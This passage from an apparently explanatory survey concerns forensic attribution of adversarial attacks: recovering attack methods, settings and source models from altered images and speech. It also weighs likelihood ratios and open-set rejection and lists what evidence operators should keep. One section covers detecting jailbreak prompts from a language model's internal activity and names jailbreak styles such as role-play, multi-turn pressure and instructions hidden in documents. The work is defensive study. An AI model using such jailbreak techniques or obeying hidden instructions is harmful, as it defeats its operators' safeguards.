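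Souri and colleagues found much the same on Tiny ImageNet. Using estimated perturbations, they recognised more than 99% of PGD and patch attacks, but only 66.3% of L2 Carlini-Wagner attacks and 57.7% of the L∞ version.

Dotter and colleagues at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, used FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner to attack AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They gave the altered images to a fairly small classifier with six convolutional layers, which had to identify the attack method. In one set of tests, all three methods used the L2 norm. In the other, DeepFool and FGSM used L∞ while Carlini-Wagner used L2. Random guessing would score 0.33.

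| CIFAR-10 test | Source model | Overall | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All L2 | AlexNet | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| All L2 | VGG16 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| All L2 | ResNet50 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| DeepFool and FGSM L∞ | AlexNet | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| DeepFool and FGSM L∞ | VGG16 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| DeepFool and FGSM L∞ | ResNet50 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

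Much of the overall accuracy comes from recognising FGSM attacks. Averaged over the other two methods, the L2 scores fall to between 0.55 and 0.68, and the scores in the second set fall to between 0.35 and 0.46. For VGG16 in that set, the classifier recognised only one DeepFool attack in ten.

The MNIST results showed the opposite pattern. Overall accuracy was 0.66 to 0.78 when every method used L2, and at least 0.99 when DeepFool and FGSM used L∞. Dotter and colleagues leave explaining the difference between the two image sets to later work. It may arise because small changes to many pixels stand out against the plain background of a digit but blend into the texture of a photograph. Whatever the cause, a result on digits is a poor guide to how well the same classifier will do on photographs.

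Another possible explanation for these scores is that the classifier learned to recognise only the size of a perturbation. FGSM changes every image by the maximum amount allowed, whereas DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are designed to keep the change as small as possible. Dotter and colleagues tried to test this explanation by grouping attacks with perturbations of similar size and classifying them within each group, but they could not draw a conclusion because the groups contained very unequal numbers of each method.

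The experiment by Nicholson and Emanuele is better evidence that different methods produce perturbations that differ in more than size. Their FGSM, L∞ PGD and square attacks all used the same four budgets, so the budget alone could not separate them, yet the classifier almost always identified the method when it had the true perturbations. They also plotted two measures of image quality and found no obvious clusters by method. They compared the wrong labels that two methods produced, because a difference could have given the classifier a shortcut, and found that the labels were similar.

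The highest accuracy on photographs came from a test with very large perturbations. Guo, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning*, identified FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks on ImageNet photographs with 99.78% accuracy, using five source models. Their FGSM and PGD budgets ran from 10/255 to 200/255. Even the smallest was above Nicholson and Emanuele's largest L∞ budget, 8/255. The largest lets an attacker change any pixel by up to 78% of its full range, which anyone could see. The result is therefore weak evidence of how accurately this method would identify attacks that someone is trying to hide.

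### Recovering the settings

To recover an attack's setting, the investigator has to tell apart attacks from the same algorithm. Dotter and colleagues tried three values of each setting. On CIFAR-10, their classifier could not recover DeepFool's overshoot, scoring 0.28 to 0.36. It did better with FGSM's ε, scoring 0.48 to 0.53 for L2 and 0.67 to 0.70 for L∞.

They suggest that attacks with different settings may be very similar. DeepFool may be harder still, because the overshoot enlarges a perturbation whose size already depends on how far the image is from the boundary between classes. A large perturbation may therefore result from a large overshoot or a distant boundary, and it may not be possible to tell which from the altered image alone.

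On MNIST the pattern reversed. The classifier recovered the overshoot of L∞ DeepFool with an accuracy of at least 0.91, but its accuracy on the ε of L∞ FGSM was 0.32 for all three source models, no better than guessing. It probably missed information that was in the images, because an ε of 0.03 and one of 0.2 should leave visibly different greys on a black background. A larger network that Guo and colleagues trained on MNIST identified FGSM, the source model and the right ε out of 20 values in 98.9% of cases.

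In the same kind of test on ImageNet, Guo and colleagues correctly identified the method, source model and setting together for 94.2% of FGSM attacks, but only 63.5% of PGD attacks and 26.1% of Carlini-Wagner attacks. For Carlini-Wagner, they varied the confidence setting, which controls how firmly the model must give the wrong answer. A random guess at the confidence would be right one time in 20, so the input retains some information about it, but usually too little to recover it.

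That test treated every combination of method, source model and setting as a separate class, giving 3 × 5 × 20 = 300 classes. To avoid these combined classes, Guo and colleagues built a system with three outputs: the method, the source model and a numerical estimate of the setting. The estimate depends on the predicted method, because the same number means different things in different algorithms. One part of the system works from the altered image, while another learns to reconstruct how the attack changed the image's features. The training balances the three tasks automatically, giving less weight to those with more uncertainty.

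The fair comparison for the combined system is with three separate networks of the same design, and its gains over them on ImageNet were modest. Accuracy rose from 98.68% to 99.78% for the method and from 94.72% to 97.84% for the source model, while the root-mean-square error in the setting fell from 7.33 to 6.79. The paper also compares its figures with the 61.2% accuracy of the 300-class test, but that test counted an answer as correct only if all three parts were right.

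The error of 6.79 combines FGSM and PGD budgets, in units of 1/255, with Carlini-Wagner confidence values, which are a different quantity. For three of the source models, the error was 5.96 with FGSM and PGD, and 7.76 with FGSM and Carlini-Wagner, even though the confidence values covered only half the numerical range of the budgets. This fits the earlier finding that Carlini-Wagner settings are hard to recover.

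Goebel and colleagues estimated two settings of PGD, the step size and the number of steps. The step sizes were 1, 2 and 3 pixel levels, and the best features gave a root mean square error of 0.535. Always answering 2 would give 0.816, so the classifier had learned something about step size. The numbers of steps were 8, 12 and 16, and the errors ranged from 3.42 to 4.17. Always answering 12 would give √((4² + 0² + 4²)/3) = 3.27, which is better than any of their estimates.

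Settings are also harder to recover when the possible values are close together. Nicholson and Emanuele added four smaller budgets for L2 PGD, from 0.1 to 0.4, to the four they already had. Accuracy with JPEG-based estimates fell from 85.05% to 72.11%, and the classifier misidentified most L2 PGD attacks except those with the largest budgets. Accuracy with the true perturbations was still 97.18%, so the JPEG-based estimates had lost much of the information needed to tell the attacks apart. They suggest training a network to estimate the budget, ε, as a continuous number. A real attacker can choose any value, not just one of those tested.

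### Source models and methods outside the training data

All of these figures come from attacks that resemble the training examples. An investigator will also encounter known methods computed on unfamiliar models, and methods missing from the reference collection.

*PRAT* tests the first case by dividing its images by source model and trying its system and several ordinary classifiers across the divisions. Results from Goebel and colleagues give some reason to expect a method's signature to carry over to other source models. Using co-occurrence features, they separated FGSM from PGD very well but often confused the two source models, so the traces of the method cannot have been specific to one model. But both models were in the training data and both are conventional image classifiers, so the evidence is weaker for a model of a different design.

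To test identification of unseen methods, *PRAT* split its attacks into two groups with no method in common. It trained the system on one group and tested whether it could identify just the family of each attack in the other. The three families were gradient-based attacks, attacks that use only the target's decisions, and universal perturbations. The system chose the right family 57.2% of the time, compared with one third for random guessing.

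This score depends on how the researchers define the families. The table of attacks in *PRAT* puts some of the blur, noise and contrast changes in one family, but the text puts them in another. Those attacks use no gradient or careful search, so their family is not obvious, and moving them would change which answers count as correct.

The test also required the system to choose a known family, so it could not label an attack as unfamiliar. Dotter and colleagues also left out an "unknown" class, though they say practical use would require one. Nicholson and Emanuele point to training techniques meant to lower a network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but did not try them.

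Guo and colleagues also tested unaltered images that a detector had wrongly flagged as attacks. They added "clean" as a fourth answer alongside the three attack methods, and accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 99.81%. Since the training data included clean images, this shows only that the system can handle an additional class it was trained on. The large perturbations in the attacked images would also have made clean images easy to recognise.

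### Jailbreak prompts

With jailbreaks, an investigator usually has no original prompt to subtract, and the attacker changes the meaning of the text instead of adding a faint pattern to it. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) looks for evidence in the language model's internal activity as it reads the prompt.

They gave jailbreaks and harmless prompts to eight models, including versions of GPT-J, Llama and Mistral, and recorded the numbers that each layer produced. For each layer, this gives a three-dimensional block of data: N prompts, by T positions in the text, by d values at each position. They then approximated the block X as a sum of R simple patterns:

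X ≈ Σᵣ aᵣ ∘ bᵣ ∘ cᵣ

For each pattern, aᵣ describes how strongly the pattern appears in each prompt, bᵣ how it varies along the text, and cᵣ which internal values it involves. The symbol ∘ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the others. Each prompt has R numbers, one from each aᵣ, which a small classifier uses to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

The two kinds of prompt formed clearly separate clusters, and the researchers describe similar patterns across the models. They also blocked attacks by skipping the layers with the strongest signals. In a Llama model with its safety training removed, this stopped 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts.

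The classifier detects jailbreaks but does not identify their type. It also requires access to the model's internal values, so the model's operator could use it, but an investigator with only the prompt could not apply it directly.

Kadali and Papalexakis list several ways of attacking a language model that could serve as classes for attribution, including role-play, disguised instructions, pressure over several turns and instructions hidden in documents. Researchers could label examples of each and train a classifier on the same internal patterns. The labels would be less clear-cut than those for image attacks, where researchers know which method, such as PGD, they used to make each example. A single prompt can combine role-play with disguised instructions and so fit two classes.

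## How far can a match to a known method be trusted?

A classifier's accuracy on a benchmark is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly. An investigator with one attack to explain needs to know the probability that method A made it, given that the classifier labeled it "A". This probability also depends on how common A is and how often attacks by other methods get the same label, including methods missing from the training data. A classifier that does well on a benchmark can therefore be wrong most of the time when it assigns a particular label.

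### From accuracy to probability

The likelihood ratio can compare attack methods in the same way as it compares explanations for two linked incidents:

LR = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

Here H₁ could be "method A made this attack", H₂ "another method made it", and E the classifier's answer. The odds on A after the answer equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

In this example with illustrative numbers, a classifier can identify 13 equally common methods. It labels 80% of method A's attacks as A, along with 5% of attacks from the other 12. Half of all attacks come from methods outside these 13, and because the classifier has to choose one of the 13, it labels 20% of those attacks as A.

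| Method behind the attack | Attacks | Labelled "A" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 |
| The 12 other listed methods | 1,200 | 60 |
| Methods outside the list | 1,300 | 260 |

If every attack used a listed method, A would have produced 80 of the 140 attacks labelled "A", or 57%. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.05 = 16, but this only raises the odds on A from 1:12 to 16:12. When attacks using unlisted methods are included, A produced 80 of the 400 attacks labelled "A", or 20%. The label is now given to 12.8% of attacks that used other methods (320 of 2,500), and the likelihood ratio falls to 6.25.

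Both calculations use the same classifier. A closed-set test covers only the first two rows of the table, so an investigator gets no warning from it about the third.

Unaltered inputs cause the same problem when detection is unreliable. The raw-image classifier that Goebel and colleagues trained correctly labelled 70.4% of the weakest FGSM attacks computed on VGG16, but it also gave that label to 11% of unaltered images. If 10 images in 1,000 were such attacks and the rest were unaltered, the classifier would correctly label about seven attacks and give the same label to about 109 unaltered images, so a match would be right about 6% of the time.

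### Methods that leave similar traces

Some attack methods are hard to tell apart even when the exact perturbation is known. On CIFAR-10, Souri and colleagues gave their classifier the true perturbations, and it still recognised only 71.6% of L∞ Carlini-Wagner attacks, so a missing original image cannot explain those errors.

Investigators confuse Carlini-Wagner with DeepFool, possibly because both methods concentrate their changes in the same places, which leaves a classifier fewer differences to tell them apart by. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026), the perturbations from both methods followed the edges in the picture, while those from FGSM, PGD and other attacks looked more like random noise.

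Other methods are nearly identical to each other. In *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks*, Villalba, Joshi and colleagues (2021) studied attacks on systems that recognise speakers by their voices, as part of DARPA's RED programme. They chose the attack settings at random and trained a classifier to separate eight kinds of attack and unaltered recordings. It was 90.2% accurate overall, but it identified only 42.7% of PGD attacks with an L2 budget and labelled 46.5% of them as PGD with an L1 budget. (The 46.5% is from the paper's table; its text gives 33%.) The classifier also confused L∞ PGD with iterative FGSM, which is the same algorithm without the random starting point.

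An investigator can avoid some of these errors by giving a less specific answer. If the L1 and L2 versions of PGD count as one class, the same classifier puts 98% of the L1 attacks and 89% of the L2 attacks in it. The answer is then much more likely to be right, but it no longer identifies the norm.

Traces that different attacks share hinder attribution, because a classifier has to find what differs between the attacks, but they help with detection. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a detector trained only on PGD attacks also detected Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack and two other kinds of attack well.

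When an attack combines several methods, more than one attribution can be correct. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) describes AutoAttack as including a version of PGD, the square attack and a third method called FAB. In its usual form, AutoAttack runs its component attacks in turn, trying each one only on the images where the earlier ones failed, so a given altered image may come entirely from the square attack. Both "AutoAttack" and "square attack" would then be correct, since the first names the package and the second names the algorithm. An attacker can also change a few lines of a public method, and a classifier may still match the result to the original with high confidence.

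### Unfamiliar and multiple source models

An attacker without access to the target model's internals may compute the perturbation on several source models at once, hoping that whatever fools all of them will also fool the target. This makes the traces of each source model less distinct.

Suppose the attacker wants to lower the scores of both the earlier linear model, with weights 2, −3 and 0.5, and a second model, with weights −1, −1 and −2. Adding the weights gives 1, −4 and −1.5, so FGSM lowers the first pixel and raises the other two. On the first model alone, it would have lowered the third pixel, and on the second model alone, it would have raised the first. The combined pattern therefore lowers both scores but matches neither model. The three changes are still equal in size, so an investigator could recognise FGSM, but a classifier that has to name a single source model would give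 a misleading answer.

A classifier trained on attacks against one kind of model may not recognise attacks against another. Villalba and colleagues tested the classifier they had trained on attacks against speaker identification on related tasks. It was 84.6% accurate on speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to a claimed person. On speech recognition, which turns speech into text, it was 5% accurate and labelled about half of the attacks as unaltered.

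In the second test, Villalba and colleagues changed the target model, but they also used recordings from another collection and attacks from a public toolkit instead of their own code, so the new model may not have caused the drop. The drop still shows that a benchmark score can badly mislead an investigator whose case differs from the training data in several ways, as most real cases would.

### Compression, resizing and photographs

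Many services shrink or compress the images they receive, and people pass images on as screenshots or photographs of a screen. Each step can damage the signature.

JPEG compression can erase some parts of a perturbation and exaggerate others. It divides an image into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Suppose it rounds one pattern's strength to the nearest multiple of 20. If the original strength is 43 and the attack raises it to 48, both round to 40 and the change disappears. If the original is 48 and the attack raises it to 53, they round to 40 and 60, so a change of 5 becomes a change of 20.

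Resizing destroys the clearest mark of FGSM, its equal steps. If a service halves the width and height of an image by averaging each block of four pixels, it also averages the four changes of +ε or −ε. If the signs are random, one block in eight keeps a change of the full size ε, and in three blocks in eight the changes cancel out. Photographing a screen changes the angle and lighting, and adds blur and the camera's own noise and compression.

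Nicholson and Emanuele provide indirect evidence of how much compression removes. Their JPEG-based estimates, which consist of the material that compression removes, identified the attack class about equally well at a quality setting of 75 and at a much harsher 25. An investigator who receives only the compressed copy does not have that material. Some of the signature may survive in the copy, but their experiment did not test this.

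Processing an image may destroy the attack's signature without stopping the attack. Nicholson and Emanuele cite earlier work on perturbations designed to survive JPEG compression. A forensic classifier would need training examples processed the same way as the case images, and its error rate would have to be measured separately for each kind of processing.

### What a missing original costs

Nicholson and Emanuele's figures also show how much weaker a match becomes when the investigator has no original to subtract. With 17 equally common classes and errors spread evenly among them, an accuracy of a gives each match an average likelihood ratio of

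LR = a / ((1 − a) / 16)

The 99.4% accuracy with the true perturbation corresponds to a ratio of about 2,650. The ratio falls to about 91 with the JPEG-based estimate and to about 19 with only the altered image. This loss is far larger than the fall in accuracy suggests.

However, errors were more common for some classes than others, so an investigator should use the error rates for the matched class. A match to one of the harder classes, such as L2 PGD with a small budget, deserves much less weight than the average match.

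### Letting the classifier answer "unknown"

The obvious remedy for unlisted methods is open-set recognition, in which the classifier identifies inputs from known classes and rejects the rest.

The simplest version assumes that unfamiliar inputs get low confidence, so it rejects any input for which the classifier's highest confidence falls below a threshold. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives two reasons to doubt this assumption: the range of possible unknown inputs is vast, and some of them produce high confidence anyway. Another version measures how far an input's features lie from those of each known class and rejects inputs that are far from all of them. A third trains on artificial unknowns. *Face-trace* (2026), a study of how to identify the generators of synthetic faces, describes a system that simulates the traces of unknown generators to learn where the known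 classes end.

Villalba and colleagues tested a distance-like score on adversarial attacks. They reduced each recording to a short list of numbers, which they called its signature, and computed

score = −log [ (1/N) Σᵢ P(x, Xᵢ | same) / P(x, Xᵢ | different) ]

Here x is the new signature, Xᵢ is the set of stored signatures for known method i, and N is the number of known methods. Each term is a likelihood ratio that compares the hypothesis that x and Xᵢ share a method with the hypothesis that they do not. If x resembles none of the known methods, the average is low, so the minus sign makes the score high.

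In one experiment, FGSM and PGD were the known attacks and Carlini-Wagner was the unknown one. The equal error rate was 19%, so at the threshold where both errors were equally common, the system mistook 19% of known attacks for unknown ones and the same share of unknown attacks for known ones. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *AdvEst*, reduced this rate to 9% by training on true perturbations and then using a denoising network to estimate the perturbation in each test recording.

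Both figures apply only when the recording is already known to be an attack. When the test also included unaltered recordings, the error rates rose to 37% and 38%, because unknown attacks are easily confused with unaltered speech.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the 9%. When Joshi and colleagues used the true perturbations in the test as well, the error rose to 17%, even though the true perturbations are better evidence. They suspect that the denoising network fails in a distinctive way on unfamiliar attacks, which makes those attacks easier to spot. If so, the 9% may depend on one network's weaknesses. In addition, all the unknown attacks were versions of Carlini-Wagner, which works quite differently from FGSM and PGD. A new variant of PGD would probably be harder to reject.

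Rejection would still help a great deal in the illustrative example. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts 9% of unlisted attacks and wrongly rejects 9% of listed ones, and that these errors are unrelated to the label it would have given. About 73 of A's attacks keep the label "A", along with 55 from other listed methods and 23 from unlisted ones. A match to A is then right 48% of the time, compared with 20% without rejection. If both error rates are 38%, a match is right only 27% of the time, and the investigator also loses 38% of the correct matches.

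In practice, the errors and labels are probably related, because an unlisted method that resembles A is the most likely to be labeled "A" and the least likely to be rejected. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, found this pattern in ordinary image recognition, where classifiers confidently accepted unknown inputs that were close to a known class. More powerful networks could make the problem worse. Chen, Xiao and Fang propose checking whether there is enough evidence for the predicted class specifically to accept the input, instead of applying a single threshold to every class.

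### Recent open-set research

The open-set tests by Villalba, Joshi and their colleagues date from 2021 and 2022. Work from 2025 and 2026 appears to deal mainly with related problems, especially identifying which generator made a synthetic image. Those problems resemble attack attribution because new generators, like new attack methods, keep appearing.

*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) reports an experiment with 27 image generators. In each of five random splits, a classifier was trained on 17 generators and tested on images from all 27. In a closed-set test, it identified the known generators 95.8% of the time. Its average open-set score was 0.875. This score combines the share of images from known generators that are classified correctly with the share of images from unknown generators that are wrongly accepted, as the confidence threshold varies. It can't exceed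 the closed-set accuracy, so 0.875 is fairly close to the maximum of 0.958.

Rejection worked least well for fine-tuned versions of known generators, which the classifier assigned with high confidence to a closely related known generator. For adversarial attacks, the equivalent would be a modified public method. Attackers are more likely to modify a public method than to invent a new one, so this weakness matters more than one would expect from the average score.

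Researchers disagree about whether a better closed-set classifier is also better at rejecting unknowns. According to the review of earlier work in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), the two abilities tend to go together. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026), a study of encrypted network traffic, argues that training can bring them into conflict. Pushing the known classes apart makes them easier to distinguish, but it also spreads them over more of the feature space, so an unknown input is more likely to land near one of them.

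Both claims could be true. A stronger network may learn better features for both tasks, while a particular training technique may improve one and worsen the other. Either way, closed-set accuracy can't replace a test on methods left out of training.

An investigator works at one threshold and needs the error rate at that threshold, which an average over all thresholds can hide. In the traffic study, with thresholds that accepted 95% of traffic from known applications, a rule based on distance accepted 34% of unknown traffic, while a rule based on confidence accepted 61%. Yet a common summary score that averages over all thresholds was nearly the same for both rules.

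### What to do with an unknown attack

An "unknown" label means only that an attack matches no method on the list, so two attacks with that label may have nothing in common. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025) makes this point about image generators, noting that an open-set system puts all the unseen ones in a single class, which is much easier than telling them apart.

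Investigators could instead compare two attacks directly to judge whether the same method made both. For pairs of known attacks, Joshi and colleagues achieved an equal error rate of 5.1%. At that threshold, a "same" answer has a likelihood ratio of about 0.949/0.051, or 18. For pairs of unknown attacks, where investigators most need the comparison, the error rate was 29%, so the ratio was only about 2.4. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the comparison may help show whether two attacks share an attacker, though that depends on how rare the method is.

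A team can also collect examples of a new method and add it to the classifier. Moayeri and Feizi (2021), in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*, tried to do this with few examples. They took a network that had already learned general image features from unlabelled pictures and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. With five examples of each of eight attack types, the classifier was right 27.1% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. With 25 examples of each, its accuracy was just over 40%. A team can therefore start to recognise a new method after a handful of incidents, but not well enough to rely on a single match.

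### Calibrated scores

A classifier usually gives a confidence score with each answer. The scores are calibrated if answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. To calibrate a classifier, researchers run it on a separate set of attacks of known origin, compare the scores with the share of correct answers, and fit a correction.

A calibrated score still depends on the mix of attacks in the set used to calibrate it. Suppose that set contains 13 equally common methods and the classifier gives method A a score of 0.9. The odds on A rise from 1 to 12 before the match to 9 to 1 after it, so the likelihood ratio is 9 × 12 = 108. If only one real attack in 100 comes from A, and the other methods keep their relative shares, the starting odds are 1 to 99. The odds after the match are then 108 to 99, a probability of 52% rather than 90%.

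For this reason, forensic examiners in other fields often report a likelihood ratio and leave the starting odds to whoever weighs the other evidence. But a computed likelihood ratio is not necessarily calibrated. Villalba and colleagues computed log-likelihood ratios for their comparisons and judged them by equal error rate, which depends only on how well the scores rank the comparisons. Doubling every logarithm would leave the equal error rate unchanged, but it would square every likelihood ratio, turning 100 into 10,000.

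The amount of test data also limits the likelihood ratio that an examiner can justify. If 100 attacks by other methods produce no false matches, the true rate of false matches could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Even if A always matches, those tests support a ratio of only about 33. To support a ratio in the thousands, researchers would need thousands of test attacks that resemble the case. More calibration on listed methods would not show how the classifier will score an unlisted one.

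### Pooling several inputs from one campaign

An attacker who sends many altered images gives the investigator more evidence. If the classifier's errors were independent, the likelihood ratios would multiply, and three matches with a ratio of 16 each would give a combined ratio of 16³ = 4,096.

But some errors affect every input in a campaign. If an unlisted method resembles A, the classifier may label all of that method's attacks "A". The same can happen if every image went through the same compression or came from the same unfamiliar source model.

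In the illustrative example, suppose investigators have three images that they know came from one method, and the classifier labels all three "A". If errors on different images are independent for the listed methods, three images made with A would all get that label 0.8³ = 51% of the time, and three images made with another listed method almost never would.

If errors on unlisted methods are independent too, these methods produce three matches only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time, and the probability of A rises from 20% to 83%. If instead the classifier always answers "A" for one unlisted method in five and never for the rest, unlisted methods produce three matches as often as one. The probability of A then falls slightly, from 20% to 16%, because A would have produced at least one mismatch about half the time.

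Pooling reduces errors that vary from image to image, such as those caused by a busy background. It works best when the images show different scenes and reached the investigator by different routes. To measure the benefit, researchers should test whole campaigns, including some that use methods left out of training, and count each campaign as one case. Investigators also need a reason besides the matching labels to think the images belong together. Otherwise, they are using the same evidence twice.

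### What a security team should preserve

The operator of a target model has to decide before an incident what evidence to keep, because investigators can't recover anything the operator has already overwritten.

- **The input as received.** The team should save the original file, byte for byte, with its metadata and time of arrival. A screenshot or a resized copy may have lost the signature. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, lets others check later that nobody has changed it. Analysts should work on copies.
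- **The preprocessing.** The model may have received a cropped, resized or compressed version. The team should keep that version too, along with the code and settings that produced it, so that analysts can put their reference attacks through the same steps.
- **The model version.** Analysts need the exact weights and the output the model gave at the time. If the team has since retrained the model, the saved input may no longer fool it, and nobody can confirm that the attack worked. Souri and colleagues also found that attack methods differ in which parts of a network they affect, a clue that analysts can examine only if they have the model.
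- **The query log.** This should record which account sent each input, when it did so and what the model returned, with the inputs themselves where privacy rules and storage allow.

Investigators can use the query log to check a match independently of the classifier. Nicholson and Emanuele allowed the square attack up to 10,000 queries per image. If the classifier identifies the square attack but the log contains only a single query, the attacker may have run the search on another model, or the classifier may be wrong.

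The team should also look for the unaltered original. Attackers often have to start from an existing picture, and a search may find it if it is public. Subtracting it from the attack image gives the true perturbation if it is the same copy at the same size and compression. Otherwise, the difference will include traces of unrelated processing.

Analysts should also record the classifier's version, the methods and source models in its reference collection, the threshold, and everyone who handled the files. They should set the threshold before seeing the result. Their report should name the hypotheses they compared and give error rates from tests that resemble the case. In the illustrative example, they could write that the classifier's answer is about six times as probable if method A made the attack as it is if another method did, assuming that half of all attacks come from methods outside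 the list.

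## Can an attack reveal what the attacker knew, could do and wanted?

An attacker profile covers an attacker's knowledge, capability and objective. Researchers have recovered parts of a profile from altered inputs, mostly by choosing among candidates they had already studied. They have identified the design of the source model, the regions of an image that an attack made a model respond to, and the wrong answer the attacker wanted. Recovering a profile without known candidates is much harder, because attackers who differ in what they know, can do or want may send the same attack.

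### The design of the source model

The source model is evidence of what the attacker knew, because the attacker needed some access to it to compute the perturbation. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, tested how much of a source model's design a classifier can identify from an attack. They varied four properties of image classifiers:

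- the architecture, or layout of the layers (three versions of ResNet and two of VGG);
- the kernel size, which is the width of the small window that the network slides across the image (3, 5 or 7 pixels);
- the activation function, which each unit applies to its input (ReLU, tanh or ELU);
- the sparsity, which is the share of the network's weights set to zero (0%, 37.5% or 62.5%).

This gives 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 135 combinations, with one network for each. The researchers attacked the networks with seven methods and trained a small classifier to identify the properties. They tested it on attacks made from different images against the same networks. These are its results for two of the methods on CIFAR-10, using either the true perturbation or one that a denoising network estimated from the altered image.

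| Property | Random guess | PGD, true | PGD, estimated | Carlini-Wagner, true | Carlini-Wagner, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 20% | 96.1% | 84.6% | 97.3% | 64.1% |
| Kernel size | 33% | 97.6% | 88.2% | 98.1% | 69.8% |
| Activation function | 33% | 95.3% | 85.0% | 94.8% | 58.8% |
| Sparsity | 33% | 80.0% | 63.9% | 85.3% | 47.5% |
| All four correct | 0.7% | 73.1% | 46.1% | 79.3% | 19.4% |

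These are strong results for a closed set. Even when it had only an estimate of the perturbation, the classifier identified the correct network out of 135 for almost half of the PGD attacks.

The results were worse when the perturbation was faint or hard to estimate. In tests on ResNet9 networks alone, a classifier that received only the altered image scored 66.6% on PGD attacks but 35.4% on Carlini-Wagner attacks. Random guessing would have scored 33%. On the larger Tiny ImageNet pictures, with ResNet18 networks and the weakest L2 PGD attacks, accuracy was 99.7% with the true perturbation but 35.7% with the estimate, because the denoising network failed to recover the information in the perturbation.

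Some attacks contain little information about the source model. The square attack uses the model's outputs only to decide which of its random changes to keep, and the classifier scored 44% on it even when given the true perturbation. The classifier scored 83% and 85% on two other black-box methods, which use queries to estimate the gradient. An attacker without access to a model's internals may therefore still leave clear traces of the model's design.

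### Unfamiliar source models

Yao and colleagues also trained their classifier on attacks against one architecture and tested it on attacks against another. Accuracy fell sharply, even though the kernel sizes, activation functions and sparsity levels were the same. Training on more architectures helped, but this helps an investigator only if the attacker's architecture resembles one of them.

There was only one trained network for each combination of properties, so the classifier could have scored well by learning the traces of those 135 particular networks. If it had learned to recognise a kernel size of 5 in general, it should have done so in another architecture too. A better test would train several networks for each combination and keep some of them out of the classifier's training data.

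Adversarially trained models were also harder to identify. Their gradients are smaller, and Yao and colleagues suggest that attacks on them therefore contain less information about the model.

In *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with systems that recognise people by their voices. They attacked four models using FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and two versions of PGD, with full access to each model. Their classifier identified which of the four models had been attacked 72.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

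| True source model | Identified correctly | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 92.0% | Light ResNet34 (4.7%) |
| Light ResNet34 | 81.1% | ResNet34 (12.2%) |
| ResNet34 with squeeze-excitation | 59.5% | ResNet34 (23.9%) |
| ResNet34 | 54.7% | Light ResNet34 (24.5%) |

Most of the errors confused the three ResNet models with one another. Counting those three as one class would have raised the classifier's accuracy to about 96.5%. The source model's broad family was therefore much easier to identify than its exact version, although the test included only one model from outside the ResNet family. Joshi and colleagues did not test attacks on a source model missing from the training data.

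### From the source model to the attacker's knowledge

Yao and colleagues also tested attacks computed on a substitute model, using 27 versions of ResNet9. Their classifier usually identified which network they had used to compute the attack. It made more mistakes when attacks transferred easily between networks, because such networks have similar gradients and so produce similar perturbations. When an attacker finds a good substitute for the target, it is therefore harder to tell from the attack which of the two they used to compute it.

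A source model with the same architecture and activation function as the target may be a copy of the target or a substitute with the same popular design. An operator who has the original input can check further by computing the target's gradient at that input. If the attack came from FGSM and the sign of every pixel's change matches that gradient, the attacker almost certainly used the target's exact weights or a near copy. This would suggest a leak if the weights were secret, but not if anyone could download them.

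Knowing the source model can also help a defender. Yao and colleagues took PGD attacks that fooled a network every time and tested them on networks with different properties. Changing the activation function raised accuracy on the attacked images from 0% to 50.1%. Also changing the kernel size and sparsity raised it to 66.3%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The defence should work as long as the attacker keeps using the old source model.

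### What the attacker was aiming at

Gong and colleagues looked for evidence of the attacker's objective by reconstructing the perturbation and checking which parts of the image it made the model respond to. They trained their system on 37,500 altered images, made with FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner on five source models. For each test image, they used GradCAM to draw two maps, one showing the regions that supported the correct label and the other showing those that supported the attacker's label. In one example, the correct label was "ptarmigan", a kind of grouse, and the attacker's was "shower curtain".

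They compared each map with the one for the real attack by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover together. The score is 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. Their method's scores were more concentrated at high values than those of two other denoisers.

Another test was whether adding the estimated perturbation to the original image produced the same label as the real attack. It did 80.4% of the time for the attack methods used in training and 88.4% of the time for AutoAttack, which was not used in training. The AutoAttack test combined two familiar source models with two new ones, AlexNet and a version of ResNet50 trained to resist attacks, so it does not show how the method performs on new models alone. The rate was 63.5% for Feature Attack, another unfamiliar method, which was run on one familiar model and one new one. It was 57.1% when the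 attacker knew about the denoising network and designed the attack to get past it.

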